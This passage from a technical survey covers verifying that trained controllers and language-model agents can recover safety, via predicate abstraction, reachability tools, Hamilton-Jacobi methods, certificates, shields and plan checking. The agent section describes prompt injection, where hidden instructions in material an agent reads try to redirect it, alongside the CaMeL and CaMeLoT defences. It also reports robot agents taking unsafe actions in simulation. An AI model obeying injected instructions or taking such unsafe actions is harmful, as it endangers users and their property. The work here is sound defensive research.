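For trained controllers, researchers have taken abstraction furthest in work that does not consider E. Since 2022, Marcel Vinzent and others have developed policy predicate abstraction, which groups states into cells according to which linear constraints, called predicates, they satisfy. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ cells, even if there are infinitely many states. The abstraction has a step from cell C to cell D if C contains a state in which the policy picks an action that can lead to D. For neural policies, a solver specialised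 for neural networks checks whether each step exists. The abstraction leaves out steps the policy never takes, so it raises fewer false alarms than an abstraction of the machine alone.

Refinement adds predicates until the abstraction is safe or contains a bad path that the system can follow. A path that the system's rules allow may still be spurious because the policy never follows it. The abstraction contains a step from cell C to cell D because the policy picks the required action somewhere in C, but the policy may pick a different action in the part of C that the path reaches. The program then adds a predicate that separates these two parts of C.

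In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues replaced the network with a tree ensemble, which scores each action by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies. On their benchmarks, the ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. The group was also the first to apply the method to real-valued states. They checked whether a small robot that measures its distance from obstacles would ever drive into a wall that stood a given number of steps ahead.

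*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) handles the probabilistic case. It bounds the probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state, assuming the worst starting state and the worst resolution of everything that isn't random. A violation may consist of thousands of unlikely paths that only together exceed the bound, rather than a single path. Even if every path is real, the violation can still be spurious, because the paths may need different starting states within the same cell, in which case their probabilities can't be added together.

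Vinzent and colleagues tested policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons on planning problems such as stacking blocks. They completed the analysis for 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In ten of the 16, the policy reached an unsafe state with probability at least 0.95. In the other six, the analysis gave tight bounds on intermediate probabilities, such as 0.17 to 0.19 for a network with 64 neurons per layer, which took about two hours. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32 cases. The states in these tests were again bounded whole numbers, and the probabilistic method doesn't yet cover continuous states.

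All these abstractions use only may steps, so they can prove safety but not that a way back exists. In the probabilistic version, the abstraction gives an upper bound on the chance of reaching the unsafe states. The same method applied to the safe states gives an upper bound on the chance of recovery, but a recovery requirement needs a lower bound. For the cell 1–2 in the example, the upper bound would be 1, but the chance of recovery from 1.8 is zero.

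Policy predicate abstraction can still help with recoverability in other ways. If it shows that no path under the policy leads from some region to a safe state, the policy can't bring the system back from there, because the result covers all paths. It can also check that the policy keeps the system inside a given recoverable set such as b ≥ x, as the invariant search in the previous section does.

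A similar tool could also compute must steps. It would have the solver search for a state in C with no successor in D, rather than one with a successor in D. If the solver proved that no such state exists, there would be a must step from C to D. When the number of successors is limited, this is the same kind of problem these solvers already handle. The tool could then confirm EF safe wherever the number of steps back to a safe state is bounded, but it would still leave cells at the edge of the recoverable set undecided.

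## Proving that a continuous system can still recover

Some cells at the edge of the recoverable set may stay undecided however finely one divides the state space, but a designer often does not need the exact edge. The designer can instead find a set R of states from which recovery is certain, then prove that the learned controller never takes the system out of R. If a backup controller β reaches safety from every state in R, these two steps prove AπG AβF safe, which means that handing over to β at any moment brings the system back to a safe state.

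Both steps tolerate errors in one direction. R can be an inner approximation of the recoverable set, which may leave out some recoverable states, and the set of states that the controller visits can be an outer approximation, which may include some it never visits. If the second set fits inside R, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the controller may actually visit unrecoverable states, or one of the approximations may be too crude.

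The second step is the one that involves the trained network, so it comes first here.

### Following a whole box of states

Suppose the rover's position and charge are now real numbers, and driving any distance uses the same amount of charge. A tool that computes an outer approximation starts with a set of states, often a box. It repeatedly bounds the actions the network can choose anywhere in the set, then bounds the states those actions can lead to. Each round gives a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach in one more step.

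The computed bounds can widen even when the real states converge. Suppose a system has x′ = x + u and its controller picks u = −x/2, so each step halves x. If x starts between 1 and 2, then u lies between −1 and −0.5. A tool that adds the two ranges gets 0 to 1.5, because it combines the smallest x with the u for the largest x, and vice versa. The true range is 0.5 to 1. The computed range widens by half at each step, so after ten steps its width is about 58, while the true width is about 0.001.

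The remedy is to keep track of how u depends on x. A zonotope does this by writing all the quantities in terms of shared unknowns. Here x = 1.5 + 0.5e and u = −0.75 − 0.25e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is 0.75 + 0.25e, which gives exactly the true range. Replacing a bend in the network, such as a ReLU neuron, with a straight line adds a new unknown for the error, so some error still builds up. Tools for continuous motion often use Taylor models instead, which are polynomials with an error interval attached. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) found that converting between the two forms loses the shared unknowns in each control cycle, and that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. Its algorithm connects the two forms with less loss and was the first to analyse every problem in that year's competition for such tools.

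A recovery proof can fail when a tool loses the dependency between two variables. Suppose a tool computes that the rover's distance from the dock, x, lies between 2.8 and 3.1 and its charge, b, between 3.0 and 3.2. In the worst corner of this box, (3.1, 3.0), the rover is 0.1 units short of the charge it needs to get home, so the tool can't confirm b ≥ x. But the rover left the dock with at most 6 units and has used at least x of them, so x + b is never more than 6. The rover can't reach the worst corner, which would require 6.1 units. If b is at least 3.0, x is at most 3.0, so b ≥ x holds in every real state in the box. A tool that kept the inequality x + b ≤ 6 along with the box would complete the proof.

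### What the tools can do in 2026

An annual competition compares these tools on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 problems. The table gives times for three of the tools on some of these problems.

| Problem | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
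| Quadrotor | reach a set altitude within 5 s and stay there | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | avoid an obstacle, be at the goal after 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | the same | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit for 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

Like a simple drone, the quadrotor has twelve state variables, too many for a grid of cells, and it is still difficult to verify. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

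The two navigation rows differ only in how the controller was trained. For the second, training used whole sets of states instead of single points to update the weights, and CORA then needed about 180 times less computation. Anyone who intends to verify a controller should probably plan for verification before training.

In the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows very rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a curved function of the spacecraft's position and velocity. JuliaReach could prove the requirement for half the range of starting speeds.

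Some verdicts depend on modelling choices. In the aircraft problem from an earlier section, the tools fixed the pilot's acceleration in advance. With the middle value, all three proved that the initial descent at 22.5 feet per second was safe, but with the worst value, CORA and CROWN-Reach found violations. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found that a pendulum controller failed a requirement that the other three tools had proved under the standard timing.

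The set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no proof for a problem's full starting set covers more than 20 seconds. But if the computed sets stop growing, the result holds forever, because together they form an invariant. The rover's dock helps here because it resets the rover to exactly (0,6), so a proof for all possible trips from there to the next docking also covers every later trip.

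### Recovery from some start and from every start

For the first step, we need a set of states from which recovery is certain. Inner approximations of reachable states do not directly give us this set, since they contain only states that the system can reach. *RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, computes inner and outer approximations for controllers with smooth neurons. An overlap between the outer approximation and a forbidden region may be a false alarm, but if the inner approximation also overlaps the region, some real run enters it.

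Inner approximations are harder to get than outer ones. In one example, the outer range of the first state variable at the end of the run was 0.102 to 0.153, and the inner range was 0.121 to 0.134. For the second variable, the inner range was empty, so the tool could not confirm that any particular value was reachable. With a different network in the same system, both inner ranges were empty.

Even a good inner approximation answers the wrong question, because it says only that *some* starting state leads to the target. Suppose the rover starts anywhere between positions 1 and 3 with 2 units of charge and drives home. The dock belongs to the inner approximation, because the rover gets there from position 1. From position 3 it stops one unit short. Recoverability requires a way back from every state in R:

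∀s ∃u ∀w ∃t ≤ T: φ(t; s, u, w) is safe

Here s is the starting state, u the controls, w the disturbances and φ the state after time t. In *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, Goubault and Putot (2023) extend their method to any such sequence of "for all" and "there exists". They also point out that a temporal logic formula with deadlines becomes a sequence of quantifiers over numbers, because "always between times a and b" means "for all t from a to b" and "eventually" means "there exists a t".

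The method works because the quantifier over the controller's choices widens the guaranteed range and the quantifier over disturbances narrows it. A rover at position 2 that can move up to one unit either way can reach any position from 1 to 3. If a gust may first shift it by up to 0.2 either way, and the rover knows the shift before it moves, it can still guarantee reaching any position from 1.2 to 2.8. For curved functions, bounds on the slopes determine how much each quantity widens or narrows the range.

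Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, compute the set of starting states directly. Their program takes a box of states and tests whether the rest of the formula, from ∃u onwards, holds for every state in the box, then whether it fails for every state in the box. If neither test succeeds, the program splits the box in two and tests each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The boxes that pass the first test form an inner approximation of the recoverable set, which can serve as R. Adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation.

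One of their examples is a car that moves at speed 1 for up to half a second, against a disturbance of at most 0.01, and has to reach a position between 0.49 and 1. It covers at least 0.495 in the worst case, so it succeeds from any start between about −0.005 and 0.1, the end of the range they consider. The paper correctly places the starts from 0.05 to 0.1 inside the set. (Its sample calculation also places all starts from −0.1 to 0 outside, which is wrong for 0 itself. The error appears to be a wrong sign in the arithmetic.)

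Precision takes a lot of computation. For a two-dimensional collision problem, the program left 6 percent of the area undecided after 25 seconds. With boxes a tenth as wide, it left 0.4 percent undecided but took 52 minutes. The controls also have to be fixed in advance, so they can't react to disturbances. A backup that does react may recover from more states, so R may be smaller than necessary, but it is still valid.

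### How close the best controls can get

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability allows the controls to react. It needs a function ℓ(s) that is zero or negative exactly when s is safe. For the rover, ℓ can be the distance x to the dock. The value function V(s, t) is the smallest value of ℓ that the system reaches between times t and T if the controls push ℓ as low as possible and the disturbances push it as high as possible. The system can reach a safe state despite any disturbance exactly where V ≤ 0.

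When the weather is calm and the rover has enough time, V is the larger of 0 and x − b. At (4,2), V is 2 because the rover cannot get closer than two units to the dock. The states with V ≤ 0 are those with b ≥ x, which is the familiar recoverable set.

In continuous time, V solves an equation that works backwards from V(s, T) = ℓ(s):

min{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + min_u max_w ∇V · f(s, u, w) } = 0

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes. The first term can't be negative because V takes into account the present moment as well as the future, so V never exceeds ℓ. The second term is zero wherever it is better to keep moving, so V stays constant along a path when both sides play optimally. This is the continuous counterpart of the backward search from the dock, with disturbances added.

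In signal temporal logic, if the margin of "safe" is −ℓ, then −V is the margin of "eventually safe by time T" under the best controls and the worst disturbances. So the set V ≤ 0 contains exactly the states that satisfy ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F safe with that deadline. A second computation can then use V in place of ℓ to find the largest V that the learned controller can reach. If that value is at most zero, the controller keeps the system in the recoverable set for the period the second computation covers. This nests one formula inside another, as a CTL checker does with labels. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) extends the method to a wider range of composite tasks, though only with a finite deadline.

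Researchers usually solve the equation on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than about six variables. A drone needs twelve, so researchers now train a neural network to approximate V. The best-known method, DeepReach, sets V = ℓ(s) + (T − t)·N(s, t), where N is the network. This makes V correct at time T whatever the network's weights are. Training then reduces the amount by which V violates the equation at randomly chosen states, first near time T and then at earlier times. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach needs more data to place the boundary accurately as systems become more complex.

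These networks handle systems with far too many dimensions for any grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a small average error does not guarantee accuracy at the boundary of R, where an error in the wrong direction makes R include a state from which the system cannot recover.

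*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) gives an example with a quadrotor that has ten state variables and must avoid spheres in a room. Two earlier learning methods marked almost every safe state as safe, but they also marked states from which their own safety policies crashed. The paper's new method leaves doubtful regions unmarked and has the fewest collisions, though some still occur near the edge of the set it marks. A learned V therefore gives a good candidate for R, but that candidate needs a separate proof.

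### A number that has to fall

That proof is easier if the designer already has a backup controller β. A certificate is a function C that assigns a number to each state and has to keep falling until the system is safe. The following must hold for every state s in R that is not yet safe, and for every state s′ to which β and the disturbances can lead in one step:

- C(s) ≥ 0.
- s′ is safe or still in R.
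- s′ is safe or C(s′) ≤ C(s) − ε, for some fixed ε above zero.

Because C can't fall below zero inside R, the system must become safe within about C(s)/ε steps, on every path. This proves AβF safe for all of R at once. (C is a real-valued ranking function like those in the previous section, so it too has to drop by a fixed amount each time.)

For the rover, suppose up to k more moves can fail before it reaches the dock. Let C = x + k, and let R contain the states with b ≥ C. The backup drives the rover straight toward the dock, one unit at a time. A successful move lowers x by one, and a failed move lowers k by one. Either way, C and b both drop by one, so the rover stays in R until it docks.

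To check a certificate, a solver searches for a counterexample, a pair s and s′ that violates one of the conditions. If it proves there is none, the certificate holds for all the infinitely many states in R. When β is a ReLU network and everything else is piecewise linear, the mixed-integer encoding from the section on exact checking also works here. It needs one copy of the backup network, plus copies of C if C is also a network. The check of "safe within six more steps on some path" needed 370 copies of the controller because it had to follow every branch. A certificate avoids this branching because C already contains the claim about the future, so the solver only has to confirm that each step is consistent with it.

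A certificate also works for the system x′ = 1.5x − 0.75, where cells always left an undecided region next to 1.5. Let R be the states up to 1.49, and let C = x for the states from 1 upwards, which are not yet safe. Each step lowers x by 0.5(1.5 − x), which is at least 0.005 in R. So the system becomes safe from every state in R within about 98 steps, though it actually takes at most ten. The proof leaves out only the states between 1.49 and 1.5. A designer who needs some of those can move the limit closer to 1.5, which makes ε smaller.

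The designer still has to find C. One can train a network to serve as C, retrain it on the solver's counterexamples, and repeat until none remain. In continuous time, the third condition becomes a bound on how fast C changes as the system moves, which involves multiplying the network's slopes by the system's equations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer noted in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that nobody had scaled continuous-time verification of related certificates, which prove that a system stays safe, beyond simple linear controllers.

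The best method for the first step depends mostly on what the designer has. A Hamilton-Jacobi computation finds both the set and the best controls, but only for small systems. If the designer has a good backup, a certificate is usually the better choice, because the check concerns single steps and its difficulty depends more on the functions involved than on the number of dimensions. Splitting boxes requires neither a backup nor a well-chosen function, but like the Hamilton-Jacobi computation, it needs more computation for each added dimension.

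### Both steps in one formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can state the whole requirement in one line. Its formulas contain small programs that mix computer instructions with continuous motion. A program can assign a value, test a condition, choose freely between two branches, follow a differential equation for some time, or repeat a part any number of times, which a star indicates. If α is a program, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that ψ holds after at least one run. Recoverability is then

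[(controller; plant)*]⟨(backup; plant)*⟩ safe

The plant is the physical system, including the wind. After any number of rounds under the learned controller, some number of rounds under the backup can lead to a safe state.

The word "can" again raises the problem of whose choices count, because a run of (backup; plant)* fixes every free choice in the program, including the wind's. The formula therefore amounts to AπG EβF safe, in which the environment may help. Its second half, EβF safe, is true at (3,3) however strong the wind is.

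Replacing ⟨ ⟩ with [ ] in the second half doesn't fix this. The star also leaves the number of rounds open, so [(backup; plant)*] safe would require the system to be safe after every number of rounds, including zero. One can instead fix the number of rounds at n and require every run of that length to end safely, provided that the system stays safe once it gets there. Platzer's differential game logic offers a more general solution by dividing the choices between two players, much as ATL does. The original formula is correct when the backup and the plant have no free choice except how long to run.

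A proof of the formula usually has two steps. The first is to find an invariant, such as b ≥ x, and prove that one round of controller and plant preserves it. The second is to prove that the second half of the formula holds wherever the invariant does, using a quantity that decreases in each round.

Proof rules of this kind are poorly suited to a trained network with thousands of weights. Teuber and colleagues keep the network out of the logical proof. They start from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state, and a dL proof that every controller obeying the rule is safe forever. The program ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about a state and the action chosen there. A verifier for neural networks then checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant. If it does, the dL proof guarantees that the network is safe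 forever too.

Their running example is a car approaching another from behind. Suppose the car is closing at speed v from a distance p and can brake at a rate B. It can still avoid a crash only if p > v²/(2B). At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs more than 10 metres. If the network chooses an action ten times a second and selects constant speed, the car covers another metre before the next decision, so the envelope should permit this only beyond 11 metres. The invariant p > v²/(2B) plays the same part as b ≥ x for the rover, and full braking is the backup.

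The fastest network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot directly handle the v² in this condition. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which splits a nonlinear question into linear ones and uses exact analysis in the regions where it finds counterexamples. For networks built from ReLU neurons, it always finds either a proof or a real violation of the formula.

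They tested the combination on cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and steering under uncertainty. For the aircraft networks, they proved that some scenarios were safe for unlimited time and, for unsafe scenarios, listed the regions containing counterexamples. The closed-loop tools they compared it with could not guarantee safety for unlimited time because their approximation errors grew too large. The competition's cruise-control result, for instance, covers five seconds.

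The check also requires a permitted action in every state of the invariant, including states that the system never visits under this controller. The taxi network from an earlier section met its fuel requirement although it chose badly in most states, and it could fail such a check. An outer approximation would leave out the unvisited states.

All these proofs concern [ ] formulas, so none of them contains the ⟨ ⟩ half of the recovery requirement. The method can still prove recoverability if someone supplies a separate proof for the backup and an envelope whose invariant lies inside the recoverable set.

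### Overruling the controller while it runs

A designer can enforce the second step instead of proving it. A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and if the action would lead out of R, the backup acts instead. The network can then be of any size and quality. At (3,3), a shield for b ≥ x would replace the outward move to (4,2) with a move home. The filter in an earlier section stranded the rover at (2,2) because it blocked moves without providing a way back.

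*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the backup and the shield together with the main policy. The requirement is a safety property that a finite automaton can monitor, and the automaton's state becomes part of the system's state. The main policy learns to collect reward, while the backup policy learns only to minimise the probability of ever violating the requirement. When the main policy proposes an action at step t, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the system takes this action and the backup controls everything afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold ε_t, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

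The thresholds add up to at most ε, the total risk the user accepts. The paper's main theorem states that if the backup's own risk from the start is below ε, the shielded system violates the requirement with probability at most ε, whatever the main policy proposes.

The theorem as printed misses a case. Suppose ε is 10 percent, with thresholds of 5 percent for each of two steps. In the first step, every action has a 9 percent risk. The shield rejects the main policy's action, and the backup takes the same risk, which the theorem's condition allows. In the second step, the shield accepts an action with a 4 percent risk. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6 percent, which is more than ε. The proof adds up the thresholds of the accepted actions but leaves out the backup's risk before the first of them. Including that risk gives a bound of 2ε. For their experiments, Goodall and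 Belardinelli describe a different rule, which subtracts the immediate risk at each step from a remaining budget. This rule fixes the problem as long as it also subtracts the risk of the backup's steps.

The method has three modes. In the exact mode, the designer knows all the transition probabilities, and the shield works from the first day of training. In the model-based mode, the program estimates the probabilities by counting observed transitions. In the model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged. All three assume a finite table of states and a known number of steps within which any excessive risk shows up.

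The model-based guarantee also requires the learner to have tried every action in every state many times, which is hard to do in practice. For the 42-state rover with three actions, a six-step horizon, an error of 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, the paper's formula gives about 140 million tries for each state-action pair, up to a constant factor. One of these pairs is the move from (3,3) to (4,2). A real rover can't learn that a move is irreversible by repeating it, so the tries would have to take place in a simulator.

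The table compares the exact mode with the 2025 probabilistic shielding method from an earlier section. It shows the measured probability of meeting the requirement, with the average reward in brackets.

| Environment | Required probability | RECREG, exact mode | 2025 shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 (−21.4) | 0.990 (−26.0) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.978 (0.93) |
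| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 (26.3) | 0.985 (19.0) |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 (0.995) | 0.993 (0.966) |

RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Its result for media streaming is below the required level, but the difference is just within the reported uncertainty of 0.009. The same is true of the older shield in the third environment.

"Recovery" has a weaker meaning in this work than in the rest of this section. The backup has to keep avoiding violations, but it doesn't have to bring the system to any particular state. If the requirement is only that the rover never run out of charge away from the dock, the shield will let it drive to (4,2), since the backup can park there forever without risk.

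One of the paper's experiments shows how to rule this out. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers and has a limited supply of oxygen. Goodall and Belardinelli required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which the automaton tracks with 31 states. A backup that merely stays put would miss this deadline, so the shield has to keep the surface within reach. The networks worked from a learned model of the game, in which the shield simulated runs to estimate risk. RECREG scored higher than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate, but the guarantee here depends on how accurate the learned model is.

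## Branching formulas for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a request to act, such as by running a program, sending an email or moving a robot. The software carries out the request with one of the agent's tools, adds the result to the text and starts again.

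A model checker needs a table of states and steps, and nobody can write one for an agent built on a language model. The agent's state includes the whole text, and often images. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible texts that are 1,000 tokens long. The text also keeps growing, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and its computation tree never reduces to a finite graph. Decision diagrams would need a compact description of which texts lead the model to which request, and nobody knows of one.

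An agent's tools can make its safety undecidable even if its model is simple. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks a computer to run a program p and, if p finishes, to run a dangerous program q. Because the agent runs q exactly when p halts, no algorithm can predict for every input whether q will run. The same argument applies to recoverability if q deletes the only copy of a file. An operator can still step in to save the file while p is running, but the file can't be recovered once q has run. With limits on context and running time, the problem becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete.

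As with the softmax controller, every possible next token has a probability above zero unless the software excludes unlikely ones. If it doesn't, EπF safe is true in every state from which some sequence of tool calls could lead to safety, however unlikely the model is to make those calls. Whether the formula holds therefore depends almost entirely on the tools rather than the model.

Researchers have therefore checked other things in the agent's place: a sample of its runs, or a plan it has written down.

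### Merging runs into a tree

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test language models that control household robots in simulation. They give a model the same task several times, and the runs differ because the model's answers vary. A program merges the runs into a tree rooted at their common starting state, so runs that begin alike share a branch until they diverge. It then checks CTL formulas on this tree.

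Typical requirements are that the oven is never on while paper is near it, and that a stove which is on eventually goes off, AG(on ⇒ AF off). Zhan and colleagues mention E as a way to express reachability, but their trajectory checks used only A, because they wanted every run to be safe. For such formulas, merging mainly saves time. Checking 100 runs took 0.82 seconds on the tree and 18 seconds one by one. (Merging can also hide a failure. If one run stops with the stove on and another continues from the same point and turns it off, the first run's ending disappears unless the tree marks it.)

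The main tests used AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, with 211 scenes and five runs per task. The table gives results from a later revision of the paper, which added newer models. The models in the last three rows also received camera images.

| Model | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.9% | 54.7% | 15.0% |
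| GPT-5, with images | 67.8% | 54.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with images | 55.1% | 51.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, with images | 77.3% | 30.5% | 15.6% |

Gemma has the highest safety score, but on long tasks it was safe 87.6 percent of the time and reached the goal only 4.8 percent of the time. A rover that never leaves its dock would similarly stay safe without reaching its goal.

Written plans did much better than runs. In VirtualHome, a simulator with less physical detail, 87.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's plans were both successful and safe. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the low-level controllers that turn a plan into movements, though the tasks and simulators also differed. The 20 tasks with a lit candle support their explanation. None of GPT-5's 100 runs on these tasks was both successful and safe, and in one run the controller carried the candle straight past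 a towel. A shield that put the candle out whenever something flammable came into view still failed in most of these tasks, partly because the camera often pointed elsewhere.

The checker also gave more useful feedback than a second language model acting as judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 could revise its behaviour up to three times, the checker's counterexamples raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, while the judge's comments raised it by 5.2. The judge missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83 percent of the unsafe runs.

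### What a sample can show

A single run that reaches a safe state proves EF safe for its starting state, and a single run that enters an unsafe state refutes AG safe. Both results hold only in the simulator. For example, the household simulators don't model heat exposure, so a towel next to a candle never catches fire and the robot can always put the candle out in time. In a real house, the towel might catch fire before the robot puts the candle out.

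A finite sample of runs can't prove AG EF safe, because the next run might enter a new state from which no safe state is reachable. It can't refute the formula either, because a state from which no sampled run returned to safety may still have a path back that those runs didn't take.

Applying the usual CTL algorithm to the sampled tree doesn't show whether a safe state stays reachable. On a finite tree, AG EF safe is true exactly when every sampled run ends in a safe state. This is because every run ends at a leaf, where EF safe is true only if the leaf itself is safe, and if all the leaves are safe, every earlier node has a path to a safe leaf. A rover at (2,4) when the recording stops fails this test, although it can easily get home. A rover that may make any move passes if its sampled runs all happen to end in the dock, although it could have driven to (4,2).

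Merging can also create a false path back to the safe state. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) studies which branching-time properties an observer can refute by watching a system several times. Two runs can be enough to show that a system can do two different things at the start. If the runs diverge only after some shared steps, the same observations may have led to different states, so the inference fails unless the observer knows that those steps were deterministic.

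Suppose a log records only the rover's position. One rover drives to position 1, waits there for five steps and drives back to the dock. Another drives to position 1 and tries to leave five times, but the wind stops it each time and its battery runs out. Their logs are identical until the first rover leaves, so a program that merges the logs puts both rovers at a node with a route to the dock, even though the second rover can no longer get there.

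A tester who can save and reload the simulator's complete state can use any planner or human operator to search for a way back to safety from every state the agent visits. A successful search proves that EF safe holds at that state, but a failed one doesn't prove that no way back exists. If the searches succeed at every state in 459 independent runs, the tester has 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of runs in the simulator ever reach a state with no way back to safety. This bound applies to AπG EF safe, which lets anyone, not only the agent, choose the actions that lead back. If the simulator includes chance, a successful search may have depended on luck.

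Existing tools for statistical model checking don't take this extra step. They draw conclusions with a stated confidence from a sample of runs. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), for instance, covers properties that a finite run can refute or confirm. Zhan and colleagues add that the statistics require independent runs of one fixed process. A new prompt, sampling setting or model version changes the process, so the tester would have to start again.

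### Checking the plan

Some agents write a complete plan before they act. If the plan is a short program, its execution can be at only a finite number of points, so a model checker can handle the plan even though it can't handle the language model that wrote it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model sees only the user's trusted request and writes the plan in restricted Python. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but has no access to tools. It can supply a wrong value to the plan but can't change the plan's steps.

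CaMeLoT checks the agent's plan, which is a program, before any tool runs. It turns each point in the program into a state and labels it with the tool called there, the tools called earlier and whether each tool's inputs come from a trusted source. It ignores conditions, so either branch of an "if" may run and any loop may continue or stop. The model checker nuXmv then checks the result against CTL formulas. If a formula fails, the planning model receives the violating path and tries to repair the plan.

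Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven formulas for an agent that handles security alerts. One formula, A[¬isolate U confirmed], requires the agent to confirm which computer has a problem before cutting it off from the network. Another, AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate)), requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They made one faulty plan for each formula, and CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as expected, since CaMeL's rules check one tool call at a time.

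They also compared the two systems on 97 everyday tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, using plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The systems made the same decision in 59 of the other 75. Most disagreements concerned facts that are available only at run time, such as who can read a file.

Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples. This is true of the seven security formulas, which contain only A and keep their meaning when one deletes it. But it isn't true of everything they tested. In another experiment, a language model extracts requirements from the user's request by filling in fixed templates, which a program translates into CTL. One request was to check recent transactions and, if something looked suspicious, change the password. The resulting formula is

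AG(check transactions ⇒ EF change password)

Deleting the quantifiers gives G(check transactions ⇒ F change password). A plan that doesn't change the password when nothing looks suspicious violates this LTL formula but satisfies the original, so by Clarke and Draghicescu's test, no LTL formula is equivalent to the original. Two of the 20 hand-built cases in this experiment had this form. CaMeLoT accepted the correct plan and rejected the faulty one in all 20.

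These two cases are the closest this work comes to recoverability, and they also expose a weakness in the model. The model ignores conditions, which adds paths that the real program may never take. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this can block a safe plan but preserves possible violations, which is right for formulas with only A. With E, the extra paths can make a formula pass when the real program violates it. Suppose a mistake in the plan makes its list of suspicious transactions always empty. The program then never changes the password, but the model still contains the branch that does, so the formula passes. This is the same error as treating a may step as a must step, and a three-valued checker would return "unknown" instead.

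The same caution applies to AgentVerify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes it as treating the language model as a component with several possible answers. E then means that some answer would lead to the goal, even if the model would never give that answer.

AG EF safe would be easy to check on a CaMeLoT plan, but it would not show whether anyone could reverse the plan's effects. If the plan can always finish, the formula only requires every possible ending to be safe. Checking whether an operator could still restore a safe state afterwards would require information about what each tool does to the world, and CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes. A designer can supply part of this information as a label. For example, AG(delete ⇒ backup made) allows a deletion only after a backup. This linear-time formula helps only if the backup can restore the file.

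### Restoring a file and taking back an email

Long-running agents often save checkpoints, copies of their work that they can return to after a failure. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, use "recoverability" to mean the ability to choose properly among these checkpoints. In their definition, a recoverable system that runs into trouble selects a saved state that current evidence supports, together with a permitted next action. If the rules allow no such combination, it stops or asks for help.

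They set four requirements. The system must:

- distinguish the states it has saved from the states it may reuse;
- decide whether and how to continue, and give a reason;
- act according to that decision, which includes actually stopping when it has refused to continue;
- keep evidence of what it did and limit repeated attempts at recovery.

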